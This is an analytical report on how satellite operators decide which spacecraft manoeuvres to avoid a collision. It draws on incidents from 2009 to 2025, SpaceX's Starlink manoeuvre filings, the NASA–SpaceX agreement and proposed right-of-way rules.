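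In 2011 Iridium and the military combined their archived data to reanalyze the days before the collision, and Shepperd later reran the analysis with newer software. The table gives the collision probability from the military's data alone, then with Iridium's tracking of Iridium 33 and a cautious estimate of that tracking's uncertainty.

| Data available on | Military data alone | With Iridium's data |
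|---|---|---|
| February 7 | effectively zero | 1 in 4,000 |
| February 8 | effectively zero | 1 in 800 |
| February 9, when Iridium planned the maneuver | effectively zero | 1 in 30 |
| February 10, after the maneuver | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 13 |

The military's figure rises on the last day only because the analysts who ran the replay knew about the maneuver and discarded the tracking data from before it. With the combined data, Iridium would have rejected the maneuver. Shepperd calculates that even on the day of the collision, the company could have fired the thruster again at 15:45, about 70 minutes before the satellites collided.

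Based on the positions in Shepperd's appendix, the military's figures from February 9 predicted that the satellites would miss each other by about 226 meters if Iridium 33 stayed on course, but by only 62 meters with the planned maneuver. Iridium made the maneuver without accurately knowing the other satellite's position.

But telling the military about the plan might not have been enough. When Shepperd adds the maneuver to the military's data and keeps its uncertainties, the collision probability for February 9 is only 1 in 100 million. Those uncertainties were probably too small. Iridium already knew that its own software underestimated the uncertainty of predictions several days ahead, and widened its figures to compensate.

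Hejduk and colleagues warn that two operators who cannot see each other's plans may steer into each other, and they write that a very similar scenario led to this collision. The collision fits that scenario only in part. One satellite did make a maneuver that the trackers could not see, but nobody could steer the other one, so the question of who should yield never arose and a right-of-way rule would have changed nothing. The collision is good evidence of what an unshared maneuver can do, but not of how two operators decide who moves.

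### Aeolus and Starlink-44, 2019

Ten years later, two operators did have to make that decision. The European Space Agency (ESA) was flying Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds from an unusually low orbit. SpaceX was lowering Starlink-44, one of its first 60 Starlink satellites, to test its propulsion. In late August 2019, US tracking data pointed to a conjunction at 11:02 UTC on September 2.

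According to ESA's day-by-day account (2019), its staff contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, August 28, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening the collision probability passed ESA's maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the first time, and ESA prepared a maneuver that would lift Aeolus by 350 meters. By Sunday the probability had reached about 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before closest approach.

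SpaceX gave its account the next day, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. When it first replied to ESA, the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000. A bug in its paging system then kept the on-call operator from seeing ESA's later messages over a US holiday weekend. If the operator had seen them, the company said, the two sides would have worked out which satellite should move. SpaceX had also disabled automatic avoidance on Starlink-44 because at the time it used the system only on satellites in their working orbits.

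SpaceX had declined to act on a collision risk of 1 in 50,000, and its operator never saw the messages about the higher risk. The Associated Press' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) presented the episode as a contest of nerve, but the winner of a game of chicken knows the other car is coming. Other outlets reported that SpaceX had "refused" to move, and SpaceNews called those reports inaccurate.

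SpaceX's first reply still served partly as a commitment. "It was at least clear who had to react," ESA's head of space safety, Holger Krag, told Forbes, in a remark that the International Business Times repeated. ESA wrote that the early contact let it maneuver later without a conflict, since it knew the other satellite would stay on its predicted path.

That knowledge was uncertain by Sunday, because SpaceX had replied several days earlier, when the danger was about fifty times smaller. A SpaceX operator who noticed the rising risk but could not reach ESA might reasonably have moved Starlink-44, and ESA would then have been planning around a satellite that was no longer on its predicted path. The paging bug and the disabled avoidance system made this less likely, because neither an operator nor an automatic system was ready to move the satellite.

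ESA's assessment of the incident became more critical over time. In 2019 Krag said that nobody was at fault. In April 2021 Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, called it "indeed a close call" in which "coordination did not work very well", though SpaceNews also quoted him as saying that SpaceX had been very cooperative since then.

### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, 2021

Densing was speaking just after another dispute, between two companies that had exchanged several emails and phone calls before their satellites passed each other. OneWeb, which was building a rival internet constellation to Starlink, launched 36 satellites on March 25, 2021. They had to climb through Starlink's orbits to reach their own. OneWeb said the US military warned on March 30 that one of them, OneWeb-0178, was predicted to pass about 60 meters from Starlink-1546 on April 3, with a 1.3% chance of a collision.

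Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, gave the FCC, the US communications regulator, a timeline of what followed. OneWeb emailed on April 1, and SpaceX answered within minutes that its satellite could maneuver. The next day SpaceX explained that Starlink satellites move about 12 hours before closest approach when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 100,000.

The engineers spoke by phone at 17:30 UTC that day. The military had sent no new conjunction data message, and data from the commercial tracking company LeoLabs showed a low probability of collision. OneWeb acknowledged that its ephemerides understated their uncertainty, so SpaceX gave less weight to warnings that relied on them. SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, and both sides agreed to wait for the next message.

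At 19:15 SpaceX and OneWeb spoke again, still without new military data. SpaceX wanted to keep waiting. OneWeb needed more time to plan a maneuver than SpaceX did, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX did so and confirmed it. OneWeb shared its maneuver plan at 22:50 and carried it out at 11:27 the next morning. In the meantime, new tracking data had lowered the collision probability below the usual maneuver thresholds. The satellites passed 1,120 meters apart by the military's measurement and 1,072 meters apart by LeoLabs'.

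Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, gave a different account in a Telegraph report carried by the NZ Herald. He said that SpaceX did not respond at first and then told OneWeb's engineers not to worry. He said the engineers were unwilling to leave the matter to Starlink's software because "We had no idea how it worked". He told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had switched the system off because it couldn't do anything to avoid a collision, but he had earlier told The Verge that SpaceX disabled it to let OneWeb maneuver safely. SpaceX later wrote that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements, but OneWeb denied this.

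SpaceX's account of the switch-off is more convincing because it is specific and agrees with what McLaughlin first said. Its claim that there was no "close call" is less well supported. By SpaceX's own figures, the collision probability during the talks was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, high enough for a Starlink satellite to maneuver. The 1,120-meter miss distance also includes the effect of OneWeb's maneuver, so it does not show how close the satellites would have come without one. Both companies had a motive to shape the story, because SpaceX was asking the FCC to let it lower the orbits of 2,825 satellites and OneWeb opposed the request.

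OneWeb asked SpaceX to switch off its satellite's automatic avoidance system. Such a system normally makes a satellite safer to fly near, but OneWeb could not predict what this one would do. The company also complained, in a remark quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*, that the other side "won't understand what yours is trying to do". Switching the system off committed SpaceX's satellite to holding course, and SpaceX's confirmation let OneWeb rely on that. It also meant that Starlink-1546 would not have dodged on its own if OneWeb's thruster had failed or a third object had come along.

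The timing also determined who yielded. SpaceX had volunteered to move, and under its usual practice it could have waited until about 12 hours before the encounter to decide. OneWeb had to decide earlier, while the risk still looked serious, so it moved. If SpaceX's figures are right, OneWeb would not have needed to maneuver had it waited, but it could wait only if it trusted SpaceX to handle the problem at the last moment.

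Diana McKissock, who led data sharing at the military squadron that issued the warnings, thought the companies had done well. *Starlink and OneWeb have their first avoidance maneuver with each other's constellations* (Sutter, 2021) quotes her as saying that they had shared data and contacted each other, and that without global regulation this was "the art of the possible".

### The Chinese space station and two Starlink satellites, 2021

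China and SpaceX had no such exchange before two encounters later that year. The Chinese space station, orbiting at about 390 kilometers with astronauts aboard, maneuvered on July 1 and October 21 to avoid Starlink satellites. China complained to the United Nations about both encounters in *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2021).

The first, Starlink-1095, had come down from 555 kilometers to about 382 and stayed there. The second, Starlink-2305, was changing its orbit continuously. China wrote that the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy was unknown" and that its orbital errors were hard to assess, so there was a risk of collision.

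Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites from public data, confirmed both encounters, and The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces his findings. On July 1 the station changed its orbit at about 09:50 UTC, ahead of a pass at about 13:15 that would have come within a kilometer. Starlink-1095 appears to have made a small avoidance maneuver at around the same time, seemingly without advance communication. On October 21 the station moved at about 03:16, almost 19 hours before the pass, and the Starlink satellite does not appear to have made an avoidance maneuver.

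If McDowell is right about July, this is the clearest reported example of both sides moving without telling each other, the outcome that makes the satellite game more dangerous than chicken. But the evidence is thin. Shepperd notes that public orbit data of this kind can be off by a kilometer or two even before being projected forward. The data cannot show whether the second maneuver helped, hurt or made no difference. The estimates for October are equally imprecise. SpaceNews first reported a predicted pass of three kilometers, and McDowell later put it within one kilometer.

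The United States replied in January 2022 that its military had not estimated a significant collision probability in either case, and would have warned China directly if it had. It also said that it knew of no attempt by China to contact the military, SpaceX or anyone else in the country before the complaint. China's foreign ministry answered that Chinese authorities had emailed the US side several times after the incidents and received no reply. Both statements could be true if nobody read the address the emails went to, but neither government has released the emails or any record of them.

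Breaking Defense (2022) notes that neither government nor SpaceX published a miss distance, so outsiders cannot check who judged the danger correctly. Both sides may have judged it reasonably, since an operator who cannot predict the other satellite's next maneuver has good reason to fear a pass that looks safe to someone who can. That April, SpaceX had told the FCC that it gave its ephemerides and covariances to the US military for all operators to use. China's complaint does not mention these files, and it is unclear whether China had them or would have trusted them with a crew at stake.

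The United States had written that the encounters did not meet its emergency criteria. A Chinese spokesman responded that the United States was in no position to set such thresholds unilaterally (Zhao, 2022, *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*). China later repeated its original charge in a complaint about commercial constellations.

SpaceX responded by saying publicly that it would yield. Its *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) gives every crewed station the right-of-way, whichever country owns it. The company plans the paths of climbing and descending satellites to stay outside a zone around each station that extends 5 kilometers above and below it, 40 kilometers to each side, and 1,000 kilometers ahead and behind.

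The policy depends on knowing where the station will be. If a station raises its orbit by one kilometer a week before a Starlink satellite reaches its altitude, the station will by then be more than 1,000 kilometers from its expected position along the track. SpaceX would have to replan, and it warns that it may not have time. A station that dodges without warning, as China's did, therefore makes it harder for SpaceX to keep clear. In February 2022 China began publishing the station's orbit daily, but in the same simple public format that McDowell had used, which does not include planned maneuvers.

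### Two encounters in late 2025

In late 2025, another operator moved its satellite without notice five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, cutting the predicted miss distance from about 9,000 meters to about 60. Until then, SpaceX had put the collision probability at zero. The case is closer to the Iridium case than to the disputes of 2019 and 2021. The other operator probably didn't know that it was steering toward a Starlink satellite. SpaceX doesn't name the operator, whose version of events has not been published.

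Unlike Cosmos 2251, the Starlink satellite could move out of the way. SpaceX argues that its response might have failed if tracking had been slower or a person had needed to approve the maneuver. That is plausible with so few hours left, although the company was using the example to promote Stargaze, its tracking system. Reacting fast also carried a risk that was absent in 2009, because both satellites could have been changing course in the same few hours if the other operator had noticed its mistake and turned back. SpaceX's account does not mention any contact between the two operators.

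That December, Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, wrote that a satellite newly launched from China had passed 200 meters from Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 kilometers. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with operators of satellites already in orbit (*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*). The Chinese company CAS Space had launched the satellite on a rocket carrying nine spacecraft. CAS Space replied that it was looking into the matter and that it uses ground-based tracking to choose launch windows that avoid known objects (China in Space, *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation*).

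Independent support for SpaceX's account is partial. Particle.news' *Starlink Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite*, a summary of press coverage, reports that McDowell found a close pass in US tracking data for December 12, and that CAS Space said the encounter happened nearly 48 hours after its part in the mission ended. A second summary, Particle.news' *Starlink Reports 200-Meter Near Miss With Newly Launched Chinese Satellite*, adds that the object had not yet been identified. Without knowing which of the nine spacecraft it was, outsiders cannot tell whether it had thrusters, and so cannot tell whether anyone faced a choice about who should yield.

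CAS Space's reply points to a gap in responsibility. A launch company can choose a safe moment to release satellites, but it may not control them two days later. If the satellites' operators have not published contact details or ephemerides by then, other operators have nobody to contact.

### How cases become public

Every close pass described here involved a Starlink satellite. SpaceX has by far the largest constellation, so its satellites meet others more often, and its encounters attract more attention. These cases therefore don't show that SpaceX behaves worse than other operators. After the Aeolus story, SpaceNews reported that Iridium's chief executive, Matt Desch, had said his company made avoidance maneuvers about once a week without announcing them to the press.

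Operators also tend to publish when they want something. ESA announced the Aeolus maneuver while seeking money for automated collision avoidance. OneWeb and SpaceX gave their accounts during a license dispute. SpaceX described the late-2025 encounter when announcing a new service. China waited five months after the first space station encounter to complain to the United Nations.

Successful coordination can go unreported. In March 2020, a year before their public dispute, SpaceX and OneWeb received a warning about two other satellites. They discussed it, and the Starlink satellite moved. The case became public only because SpaceX cited it in its 2021 filing to show that the companies usually worked well together. Some failures must also go unreported, since two operators who both ignore a warning and avoid a collision by luck have no reason to tell anyone.

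For these reasons, the cases cannot show how often coordination fails. That would take a count of all dangerous conjunctions between steerable satellites, including the uneventful ones. The detailed accounts are still useful for understanding how coordination fails, even when they come from an interested party.

### Four causes of failure

Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, sorts such failures into unforeseen incidents, conflicting analyses, and differences in how much risk operators tolerate. Dividing the causes slightly differently makes it easier to judge what a right-of-way rule could achieve.

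| Cause | Cases | Would a right-of-way rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced move | Iridium 33; late-2025 maneuver | No, because nobody knew of the conflict until after the move |
| Lost message | Aeolus | Yes, if both sides could apply it without talking |
| Differing risk estimates | OneWeb; space station | Only once both sides agreed that someone had to move |
| Unclear intentions | OneWeb; space station | Yes, if each side trusted the other to follow it |

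Unannounced maneuvers need a different rule, one requiring operators to publish and screen a maneuver before making it. Iridium had no way to do this in 2009. The means existed by 2025, but the operator that moved toward the Starlink satellite was not using them. Shepperd reports that Iridium still has a few conjunctions with operators that do not share data, and expects the next great surprise to come from that group.

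A rule about who yields would have helped most in the Aeolus case. If ESA and SpaceX had agreed in advance which satellite should move above a given collision probability, ESA would not have needed an answer from SpaceX on Sunday. SpaceX's paging bug would then have mattered only if Starlink-44 had to move.

Disagreement about risk is harder to remove, because experts can reach very different figures for the same event. Silverstein describes a conjunction in April 2021 between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body. European trackers calculated a one-in-five chance of a collision, and other analysts calculated one in fifty. Both figures were high enough to justify a maneuver, but neither object could make one. Disagreement is more dangerous when only one estimate is high enough, and OneWeb and SpaceX came close to that situation. The 1.3% estimate came from a comparison of the companies'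 own orbit data, while the risk in the warnings that SpaceX considered valid never went above 1 in 10,000. The two companies could settle the matter because OneWeb's engineers admitted over the phone that their stated uncertainties were too small.

OneWeb and China could both follow a Starlink satellite's past movements, but they needed to know what it would do next, and better tracking alone would not have shown them that. OneWeb settled the question by asking SpaceX to make the satellite hold its course. Neither China nor SpaceX has reported contacting the other before the October 2021 pass, and China moved its station.

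## The operating record: who has moved, and under what agreements

A fair count of who gives way has to include uneventful cases, and the best one available comes from SpaceX, which promised US regulators a report on Starlink every six months. In its July 1 filing, SpaceX (2026) reported that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance maneuvers and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 between December 2025 and May 2026. The total was 207,152, or more than 1,100 a day. Over the same period, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 maneuvers that other operators made to avoid its satellites, excluding operators that had agreed to act first.

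On these numbers Starlink gives way to practically everyone. But the totals include many maneuvers that have nothing to do with right-of-way.

### What the totals mix together

A Starlink satellite moves when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual maneuver threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. SpaceX also uses criteria based on the predicted miss distance, but the filing gives no values for them.

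According to Space Intel Report, SpaceX satellites made 2,219 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2021, when the company's threshold for moving was a collision risk of 1 in 100,000. SpaceX said at the time that the number reflected its own standard more than the danger in orbit. It has since become more cautious, lowering the threshold at least twice.

| Six months to | Maneuvers | Threshold |
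|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,219 | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2022 | 13,612 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2023 | 25,299 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 1 in 1 million |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | lowered again |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 3 in 10 million |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 in 10 million |

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, estimated that Starlink satellites would have made about 25,000 maneuvers in the six months to May 2024 at the old threshold, instead of 50,000 (Pultarova, 2024, *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*). If he is right, lowering the threshold tenfold roughly doubled the number of maneuvers.

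The next cut to the threshold was only about threefold, yet the number of maneuvers nearly tripled, from the 50,666 that Space Intel Report gave for late 2024 to the 144,404 in Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The threshold alone probably does not explain that jump, and traffic or the miss-distance criteria may have changed too. De Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the lower threshold makes it difficult to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit.

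The latest rise is easier to interpret because the threshold stayed the same. The count grew by 39% in six months from the 148,696 maneuvers reported in Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, while the fleet grew from over 9,000 satellites to over 10,000. SpaceX also planned to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometers during 2026, which may have added encounters as they descended.

The larger difficulty is that SpaceX counts dodges around debris, dead satellites, other operators' working satellites and other Starlinks together. Only a conjunction with another operator's steerable satellite raises the question of who yields. In late 2022, according to SpaceX (2022), debris from a Russian anti-satellite test caused more maneuvers than anything else, almost 1,700 of the 13,612. By 2026 the ten objects that Starlink dodged most often were all satellites, five of them Chinese, and they accounted for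 13,541 maneuvers, 6.5% of the total. SpaceX does not say which of the ten can steer, and it does not break down the other 93.5%.

The figure of fewer than 20 may be an undercount, because SpaceX can count only the maneuvers it learns about. It could easily miss an operator that moved without telling anyone, as China's space station did in 2021.

SpaceX also has an interest in how people read these reports. It presents the high totals as proof of caution and asks regulators to demand the same disclosures from its competitors. Critics take the same totals as a sign of crowding, while SpaceX has applied to expand to 100,000 satellites. Readers can't rely on either interpretation without knowing how many of the maneuvers were needed.

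### NASA holds and Starlink moves

NASA and SpaceX signed a *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* in January 2021. NASA agreed not to maneuver in response to a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX agreed to move its satellites out of the way. Starlink satellites maneuver autonomously to avoid collisions, so a NASA spacecraft that also maneuvered might steer into one.

In normal operation the arrangement works like this:

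1. NASA sends the US military an ephemeris for each spacecraft, including planned maneuvers. SpaceX sends its own at least three times a day.
2. The military screens the paths against each other and issues conjunction data messages.
3. SpaceX uploads the messages to its satellites, which move if the risk is too high.
4. NASA's spacecraft stays on its published path until the closest approach has passed.

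NASA has to announce its maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead because, according to Hejduk and colleagues, the standard screening process takes that long. If a mission needs an unscreened maneuver on shorter notice, NASA contacts SpaceX and supplies new conjunction data messages, which SpaceX uploads outside the normal cycle. Even in an emergency, NASA aims to give eight hours' warning.

The right-of-way saves NASA fuel and avoids interruptions, but it also obliges NASA not to change its plans at the last moment.

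Under the agreement, NASA also keeps to its path "unless otherwise informed by SpaceX", so if NASA hears nothing, it can assume that Starlink will move. ESA had no such default in 2019, so it could not have inferred from an unanswered message about Aeolus whether Starlink would move. NASA may have to move if a launch goes wrong or a Starlink satellite loses its guidance or propulsion. The default is dangerous only if a Starlink satellite fails and SpaceX doesn't notice in time to warn NASA.

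Very little in the agreement is enforceable. Both sides promise "reasonable efforts", and it creates no legal claims beyond existing law. It lasts at most ten years, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice. Both sides keep to it because neither gains by departing from it during a conjunction.

Hejduk and colleagues, who include staff of both organizations, call the approach "effective and workable", though they acknowledge that it makes one side do all the maneuvering and restricts the other. Their judgment is informed but hard to check, because neither organization has published a count of the conjunctions it has resolved this way. Jonathan McDowell, the astrophysicist who tracked the Chinese station's encounters, said in Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* (2021) that bilateral agreements were a start, but that orbit would eventually need international traffic control.

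### Early for one side, late for the other

A different arrangement, which SpaceX calls time-domain deconfliction, applies to satellites passing through Starlink's orbits. The crossing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision until the time of closest approach nears, when responsibility passes to Starlink.

SpaceX doesn't say when the handover happens. Suppose it comes 12 hours before closest approach, which is when SpaceX told OneWeb in 2021 that Starlink satellites usually move. The crossing satellite's operator finds the conjunction three days ahead, publishes a new path and completes its maneuver with 36 hours to go. New screening results reach the Starlink satellite well before the handover, and it moves only if a risk remains because the other satellite's thruster failed or its maneuver fell short.

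Splitting responsibility by time lets one satellite back up the other without the risk that both dodge at once. OneWeb gave up that backup in 2021 when it had SpaceX switch off automatic avoidance. With a time split, the two operators also don't need to discuss every conjunction. But the crossing satellite must not maneuver after the handover, because a late correction could conflict with Starlink's.

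The arrangement may shift less of the maneuvering than it seems to. Three days ahead, the collision probability is usually still low, so an operator with the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 will often see no reason to act before the handover. The Starlink satellite, with its threshold of 3 in 10 million, then moves. Crossing satellites would take on a large share of the maneuvers only if they used a much lower threshold than usual, and SpaceX does not describe any term requiring that. It reports that maneuvers by crossing satellites are hard to count accurately, because the operators do not have to contact each other about each one.

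### China's message of October 2025

NASA and China's space agency have had to handle each conjunction through separate messages. US law restricts most direct dealings between the two. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* quotes Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, describing years of crude contact through emails and dropboxes. When NASA saw a dangerous approach, it would write to the Chinese, "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you." Often the Chinese did not reply. In one case China maneuvered anyway, without harm.

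On October 1, 2025, the Chinese agency initiated contact with NASA about a conjunction it had found between a Chinese and an American satellite. It recommended that NASA hold still and offered to do the maneuver. Drew told a congress in Sydney the next day that this had never happened before. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* (2025) adds that the message indirectly suggests that China can now detect such conjunctions and begin to coordinate with others.

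Both sides have now used the same arrangement, in which the operator that sends the message moves its spacecraft and the one that receives it stays on course. This suits poor communication because an offer to move needs no reply. The two sides would need a tie-breaker if both wrote at once. The arrangement also depends on the receiver staying on course, which China did not do in the case Drew recalled.

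One message is weak evidence of a regular practice. Drew did not identify the satellites or give a collision probability, and the public accounts do not confirm that China carried out the maneuver. According to The Space Review, it is unclear whether China has changed its policy out of concern for safety or because it has more to lose as its own constellations grow.

### Why Starlink nearly always moves

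SpaceX's caution explains most of the record. A rising collision probability passes its threshold long before anyone else's, so the Starlink satellite moves first and the other operator has no reason to. If so, other operators should move only when they are unusually cautious or need to decide earlier than SpaceX does. Two of the best-known exceptions fit this explanation, since the Chinese station had a crew aboard and OneWeb needed more time to plan.

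The filings allow a rough check. In late 2022, when SpaceX's threshold was only ten times stricter than usual, other operators asked about five times to move instead of SpaceX. The number was below 10 in late 2024 and below 20 in the latest filing, even as SpaceX kept tightening its threshold. So the extreme caution of recent years did not create the pattern, and a tenfold difference seems to have been enough.

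Explicit agreements account for less of the record. SpaceX reports coordinating with other operators "hundreds of times" in a period with more than 200,000 maneuvers. That figure understates the effect of standing agreements, which don't require contact for each conjunction. Even so, five of the ten satellites dodged most often are Chinese. Those five account for 7,037 maneuvers, and SpaceX mentions no agreement that covers them.

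Starlink satellites normally dodge without asking anyone, as Pultarova (2026) explains in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. In most conjunctions, then, Starlink would move even if the other operator answered its email. When a high-risk conjunction involves an operator with no listed contact details, however, SpaceX looks for another way to reach it, and moves its own satellite if that fails. The other operator's silence mainly rules out alternatives, such as having the other satellite move early because it has fuel to spare.

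To separate these explanations properly, analysts would need the maneuvers sorted by whether the other object could steer and whether its operator had an agreement with SpaceX. They would also need other operators' maneuver counts. SpaceX complains, fairly, that few others have to publish any.

### Missing and misleading ephemerides

SpaceX spends much of its filing complaining about other operators' data. It says some operators upload no ephemerides for long periods, while others share them only before a planned maneuver, only after radar has found a dangerous approach, or too late for screening. It adds that Chinese and Russian operators, who fly a large share of the satellites that can maneuver, often provide neither ephemerides nor contact details.

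The trajectory data operators share can be wrong. SpaceX has received files that predicted that a satellite in a stable circular orbit would hit the ground. Other files drift steadily away from the satellite's real path, or give uncertainties so small that the true position falls outside them. SpaceX blames many of these errors on unreliable thrusters and badly planned maneuvers. Starlink's *Space Safety Best Practices* therefore advises operators to stop routine maneuvers with a faulty thruster until they have found the problem.

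In October 2026, SpaceX said its satellites had encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites that year, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths (WFTV, *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions*, 2026). Over six months, the company recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. The article doesn't define "close", so this number can't be compared with the count of avoidance maneuvers. It does suggest that milder surprises like the late-2025 maneuver are common.

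Other companies describe similar trouble. Josef Koller, then head of space safety for Amazon's satellite constellation, told the Sydney congress that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the constellation's orbits and that Amazon had contact details for only half. His team once telephoned a Korean operator about a conjunction and was told that nobody there had ordered anything from Amazon. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company planning its own constellation, said he also did not know whom to contact about satellite operations. Some operators will not deal with a private company, and Alta Grove reports that the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs has acted as go-between in several conjunctions for that reason.

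SpaceX lists the cases in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended, which can help show how much danger bad data causes. Space Intel Report gives the causes of the failures in late 2024, and the 2026 filing gives the most recent causes.

| Main cause | June–Nov 2024 | Dec 2025–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor predictions for objects that do not maneuver | 47 | 12 |
| Rapid changes in air drag during solar storms | 25 | none listed |
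| New satellites without adequate screening | 3 | 5 |
| Another operator's late maneuver, or its poor or missing ephemeris | 18 | 2 |
| Outage of the warning service | none listed | 3 |
| Faults on the Starlink satellite | 7 | none listed |
| **Total** | **100** | **22** |

Failures fell by more than three-quarters while maneuvers quadrupled. In the latest period, only two failures clearly involved another operator's maneuvering satellite. HydroGNSS-2 had an inaccurate ephemeris, and a Russian satellite had none. Three of the five cases with new satellites came from one Chinese launch in December 2025. Bad data from other operators' maneuvering satellites therefore seldom causes Starlink's avoidance system to fail. It probably causes extra maneuvers more often, because a satellite has to leave more room when its neighbor's predicted path is unreliable.

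SpaceX's practice also has limits. According to research by the tracking company COMSPOC that Pultarova describes, each avoidance maneuver disrupts path forecasts for several days, and the satellite may end up as much as 40 kilometers from its forecast position. Anyone who does not use Starlink's ephemerides faces that problem more than 200,000 times every six months. These files cover 72 hours, according to the Starlink page for satellite operators, whereas NASA's handbook calls for seven days in low orbit. An operator that plans four days ahead therefore cannot see a Starlink satellite's planned position that far out.

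### Whether a habit of yielding is a convention

The NASA agreement is a convention, since each side does its part because it expects the other to. Starlink's general practice only partly fits that description. Other operators may hold their course because they expect Starlink to move, but Starlink's software doesn't depend on their holding course, since it would also dodge a piece of debris that posed the same calculated collision risk.

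The habit isn't entirely one-sided, since SpaceX lets another operator move when it asks to and accepts early maneuvers by crossing satellites. But operators that rely on Starlink depend on a company policy, and SpaceX has already changed its threshold several times without needing anyone's consent.

The policy serves SpaceX's own interests. At $1,000 per maneuver, a threshold of 3 in 10 million makes sense only if a collision would cost about $3.3 billion. No single Starlink satellite is worth that much, but debris from a collision would threaten thousands of others, and SpaceX could also lose its regulators' goodwill. An operator with so much at stake will move even for another operator that contributes nothing.

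That makes the habit easy to exploit, because another operator can save fuel by keeping a high threshold for maneuvering and leaving avoidance to SpaceX. Honghu-2, a single Chinese test satellite, caused 1,143 Starlink maneuvers in one six-month period and 1,740 in the next, nearly ten a day. We can't tell from these counts whether its operator was exploiting SpaceX, because a satellite that had the right-of-way and properly kept its course among the Starlinks would produce the same record.

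If another operator never yields but publishes its satellites' paths and keeps to them, SpaceX has to use some fuel to avoid them. The danger that the NASA agreement was designed to remove arises when an operator neither yields nor holds a predictable course. If SpaceX wanted something in return for always moving, it would do better to ask other operators for accurate ephemerides than to ask them to do some of the maneuvering.

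### A second fleet with the same habit

Always yielding works for one operator among any number that hold their course, but it is not enough on its own when two operators do it. If another constellation copied Starlink's threshold and its late, automatic decisions, satellites from both fleets would start to dodge in the same conjunctions.

A very low threshold makes this worse when two fleets apply it separately, even if it is sensible for one fleet. At a threshold of 3 in 10 million, nearly every conjunction that triggers a maneuver would have ended harmlessly anyway. Suppose the collision probability is 1 in a million and both satellites move without seeing each other's plans. If the chance that their maneuvers bring them together is even 1 in 10,000, a collision is a hundred times more likely than if neither had moved.

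Hejduk and colleagues concluded in 2023 that making one party responsible for all avoidance was unlikely to scale to several large constellations that steer themselves. The number of agreements alone would grow quickly. Among ten such operators, one that yields to all the others needs at most nine agreements. If no operator has that role, each of the 45 pairs needs its own agreement on who moves. A split by time could work for some pairs, but not for two constellations that both stay in their working orbits, because there is no crossing satellite to go first.

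Koller said that SpaceX and Amazon share ephemerides and maneuver plans and screen their orbits, and SpaceX's David Goldman agreed that they work closely together. Neither said which company's satellite moves to avoid a collision. SpaceX's screening service for other operators typically returns results in under a minute, according to Starlink. Faster screening lets one satellite receive the other's plan before maneuvering, but two satellites that keep reacting to each other still need a rule for which should stop.

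Lewis told Pultarova that the only safe way to manage several constellations is to keep their orbits from intersecting, but that whoever occupies an altitude first then shuts everyone else out. China's Thousand Sails constellation is likely to share some of Starlink's orbital regions. Lewis also warned that each maneuver leaves a residual collision risk of about one in a million, and he expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million maneuvers as early as June 2027. His residual figure looks high, because Starlink satellites already maneuver when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million. But even at 3 in 10 million, a million maneuvers would leave up to a 26% chance of at least one collision, if the risks were independent and SpaceX had calculated them correctly.

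## The written rules that have been proposed

Starlink's practice of giving way stops working once a second fleet adopts it, but a written rule could specify in advance which satellite moves. An industry coalition, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a group of large satellite operators and the European Commission have all drafted such rules. None is legally binding so far, and they sometimes differ on which of the same two satellites should move.

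### Five ways to choose who moves

Michel and Bertrand sort the possible methods into five families. They exclude brinkmanship, in which each side waits for the other to give in, because it is unsafe.

| Family | How it picks the mover | What operators must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random draw decides | The result of the draw |
| Negotiation and trading | The operators bargain, or bid in an auction | Offers, possibly over several rounds |
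| Impact-based | The effects of each maneuver on operators and users decide | Estimates of costs and lost service |
| Shared maneuver | Both satellites move, to split the cost | A joint plan |
| Rule-based | Fixed criteria decide | The facts that the criteria refer to |

They also set four tests for a method. It is fair if it doesn't systematically disadvantage anyone, and transparent if everyone involved can check the result. It is effective if it always produces one decision that the operators can carry out. To be objective, it must use measurable facts with clear definitions.

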